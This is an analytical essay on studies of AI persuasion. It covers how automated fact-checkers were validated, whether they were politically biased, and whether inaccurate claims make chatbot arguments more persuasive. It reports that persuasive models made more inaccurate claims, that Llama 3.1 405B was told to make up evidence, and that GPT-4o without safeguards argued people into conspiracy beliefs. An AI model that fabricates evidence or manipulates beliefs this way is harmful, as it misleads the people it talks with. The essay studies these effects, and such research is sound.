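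Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given their combination of model, prompt, training and use of personal information. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, which is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation had about one, since it contained 5.6 claims and 16% of them were inaccurate.

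Newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, the checker rated 83% of claims by GPT-3.5 as accurate but only 70% of those by GPT-4.5, a much larger model released more than two years later. All of these models are now out of date, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

The rates also differed between experiments. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 80% in the second experiment and 89% in the third, and GPT-4.5 rose from 70% to 81%. These differences are too large to be due to chance, even though both experiments used the same issues and the same eight strategies. As with the marketing studies, comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

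### From 198 messages to 466,769 claims

To validate the automated check, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to examine 198 messages. The fact-checkers counted the claims in each message and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. Averaged across the two fact-checkers, the counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's counts, and the accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated ratings.

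These are high correlations for a hard task. Correlations between individual fact-checkers and the automated check, or between one fact-checker and another, ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. But a correlation across messages shows only whether the automated check and the fact-checkers tend to rank messages similarly, not how often the automated check is wrong about a claim.

A checker could score every message far too harshly or too leniently, by the same amount, without lowering its correlation with people's scores. Suppose people score four messages 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the checker scores them 20, 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1, but people score three of the messages above 50 and the checker scores only two above 50.

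Averages can also hide mistakes. If a message contains one true claim and one false one, and the checker swaps their scores, the average is still 50. Matching claim counts can hide differences too. GPT-4o and a fact-checker might each find five claims in a message but have only three in common.

The choice of messages probably also raised the correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues selected messages whose average accuracy ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This was a sensible way to include enough inaccurate messages, but messages that differ greatly are easier to rank. An even spread has a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the checker's scores are otherwise unbiased, a correlation of 0.84 then implies random disagreements with a standard deviation of about 19 points. Among ordinary messages with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, disagreements of the same size would give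 a correlation of only 0.63.

All 198 messages in the validation came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study. The validation therefore didn't include messages from the models whose accuracy fell the most.

A better test would have people judge each extracted claim, so that their verdicts could be used to estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity. The checker rated 19% of claims as inaccurate. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80, the correction formula from the section on scoring gives a true share of 24% if the checker never flagged an accurate claim, 13% if its specificity were 0.90, and 6% if it were 0.85.

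The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, though they still depend on the checker making similar errors in each. The checker may well raise more false alarms on obscure claims, which the information prompt asked for, because evidence for them is harder to find. But its false-alarm rate would have to rise by about 20 percentage points to explain the whole fall from 78% to 62%. A smaller rise seems plausible, so the true fall could be somewhat less than 16 points.

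Participants rated how much they felt they had learned, and using these ratings in place of GPT-4o's claim counts gave much the same results. This separately supports the finding that information persuades, but the accuracy ratings have no similar support.

### Candidates in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The standard prompts, unlike those in the UK study, told the models to be "fact-based".

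For the US experiment, a search-based model from the company Perplexity rated whole messages or paragraphs from 0 to 100. The study didn't split the text into claims. The table shows how much lower the average rating was for messages supporting the right-leaning candidate.

| Election | Right-leaning candidate and opponent | Gap with the standard prompt | Gap when told to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
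| United States | Trump, Harris | 22.5 points | Not tested |
| Canada | Poilievre, Carney | 2.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Poland | Nawrocki, Trzaskowski | 6.3 points | 5.2 points |

The gap was in the same direction in all three countries but was much larger in the United States, where it shrank during the conversation. According to the study's regression, pro-Trump messages scored about 35 points lower than pro-Harris ones in the model's first reply and about 9 points lower in its fourth.

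To test whether this result was specific to their model, Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write a first reply to the prompts for 400 of the US participants. The pro-Trump replies again scored lower, by 49 points on average. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which model writes the text, but it is weak evidence about bias in the checker, because the same Perplexity model rated all the replies.

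The original system's first replies scored 66 on average, compared with 62 for the best of the 12 others. It combined GPT-4o with Perplexity's search, so it may have scored well partly because it drew on the same kind of sources as its checker.

### What a score for a whole paragraph measures

The checker's explanations show that it lowered scores for omissions and disputed causal claims as well as false statements. It gave 25 to a paragraph that attributed economic growth to Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs, on the grounds that much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. It accepted another paragraph's claim that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, but gave the paragraph 75 because it left out earlier statements that pointed the other way.

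It treated opinion inconsistently. A paragraph praising Harris's transparency and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0, partly for being biased. But a paragraph that called Harris "a compelling choice" scored 100, apparently because its polling figures were correct.

In the published peer reviews of the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of the journal's referees asked whether the statement that Trump managed the response to COVID-19 well is a factual claim at all. The researchers replied that factual claims lay behind the models' statements about character, and that these were inaccurate "or at least could be interpreted as such", which partly concedes the point. Splitting the paragraph about the economy would produce the claims that Trump's administration reformed taxes, that the economy grew, and that the reforms caused the growth. The first two would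 probably pass, and only the third would be in dispute.

The Canadian results suggest that the score partly reflects how subjective the text is. When the prompt told models to keep their arguments general and avoid specific facts, the average rating fell by 4.7 points and the gap between the candidates widened. A text with fewer facts has less room for factual errors, so the average rating would probably have risen if it measured only those errors. In Poland, however, avoiding facts made no clear difference to the average rating.

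### Whether the checker was biased

In the first of two tests, Lin and colleagues compared the checker with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news links from an earlier study. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. The fairer comparison is with individual fact-checkers, because an average contains less random error. The checker's correlation with them was 0.69, still slightly higher than their correlation with one another.

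This shows that the checker can rate news articles, but campaign messages contain more opinion and prediction. The test also used Sonar Pro, a different Perplexity model from the one that rated the US messages. A high overall correlation doesn't rule out political bias. To test for that, the researchers would need to see whether the checker gave harsher ratings than people did to articles that favoured one side.

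The other test addressed bias more directly. 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans read statements from the US experiment together with the checker's evaluations, and rated their agreement with the evaluations on a six-point scale. About 20 people rated the evaluation of each of the 80 statements. Average agreement was above the midpoint of 3.5 for every statement, although the lowest average was only 3.63.

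Lin and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that bias in the checker can't explain the gap between the candidates. Participants saw the checker's verdict before giving their own view, as in the second study of paltering labels in *Machine Bullshit*, so they might not have reached the same verdict on their own. Their agreement was also mild, averaging 4.37 out of 6, and the average could hide a difference between Democrats and Republicans. The conclusion would be more convincing if members of both parties had rated the statements without seeing the verdicts and still found the pro-Trump ones less accurate.

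The sources a checker finds could also introduce bias, even if it reads them fairly. If most of the pages it finds criticise a candidate, it will find more evidence against claims that favour that candidate. Repeating the check with a fixed set of sources that both campaigns accept, such as official statistics and voting records, would help to separate bias in the sources from bias in how the checker reads them.

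A checker with a general bias against the right would probably have produced more similar gaps in the three countries, but the Canadian gap was only about a tenth of the American one. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, messages for and against scored about the same. These results make a general bias less likely, but the checker or its sources could still be harsher on Trump in particular.

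The gap may also be real and have little to do with ideology. The models had to argue that their candidate was better on whatever mattered most to the participant. If the candidate's record on that issue was poor, a persuasive answer would have to stretch the facts or change the subject. A claim check can't show whether an error arose this way or because the model tends to repeat inaccurate arguments from its training data. A campaign that wants to correct its text needs to know which claims are wrong more than why, and a single score for a paragraph doesn't identify them.

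### Whether false claims make text more persuasive

If persuasive models make more false claims, those claims might be what persuades people, or they might be a by-product, because a model that makes more factual claims runs out of ones it can state reliably. The UK study has two pieces of evidence for the by-product explanation.

In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be chance. The instruction didn't help, but it also barely changed the model's accuracy, so the experiment didn't test how persuasive a much more dishonest model would be.

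The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment with a regression:

attitude change = a × total claims + b × inaccurate claims (plus a constant)

Here, a is the change in opinion associated with one more accurate claim. An inaccurate claim adds to both counts, so its associated change is a + b. The study's estimates of a and b give these results.

| Experiment | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
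|---|---|---|
| First, opening conversation | +1.21 points | −2.24 points |
| First, second conversation | +0.43 points | +0.23 points |
| Second | +0.49 points | +0.14 points |
| Third | +0.31 points | +0.01 points |

In every row, inaccurate claims go with less persuasion than accurate ones, although the difference could be due to chance in the second and third rows. This fits the by-product explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how many claims were false. The large negative figure in the first row may be due to the very small models in that experiment, which wrote worse arguments and got more facts wrong.

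The voter study also suggests that inaccuracy did not make messages more persuasive. Pro-Trump messages were rated less accurate than pro-Harris ones but were no more persuasive, and US conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. Using facts did make a difference. In Canada, the standard pro-Poilievre model raised the share of participants intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when it had to avoid facts. A referee suggested deliberately adding or removing false information to measure its effect, but the researchers left this to future work.

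An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closer to that test. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar effects. But prompting the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories.

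This doesn't necessarily contradict the UK results. There is usually true evidence on both sides of a dispute over taxes or housing, so a model can replace a false claim with a true one and lose little persuasiveness. There is much less true evidence for a conspiracy theory. The instruction may also have led the model to admit weaknesses in the theory, which would reduce belief even if its earlier arguments had contained no false claims. The instruction also allows a model to mislead by selecting some true facts and omitting others.
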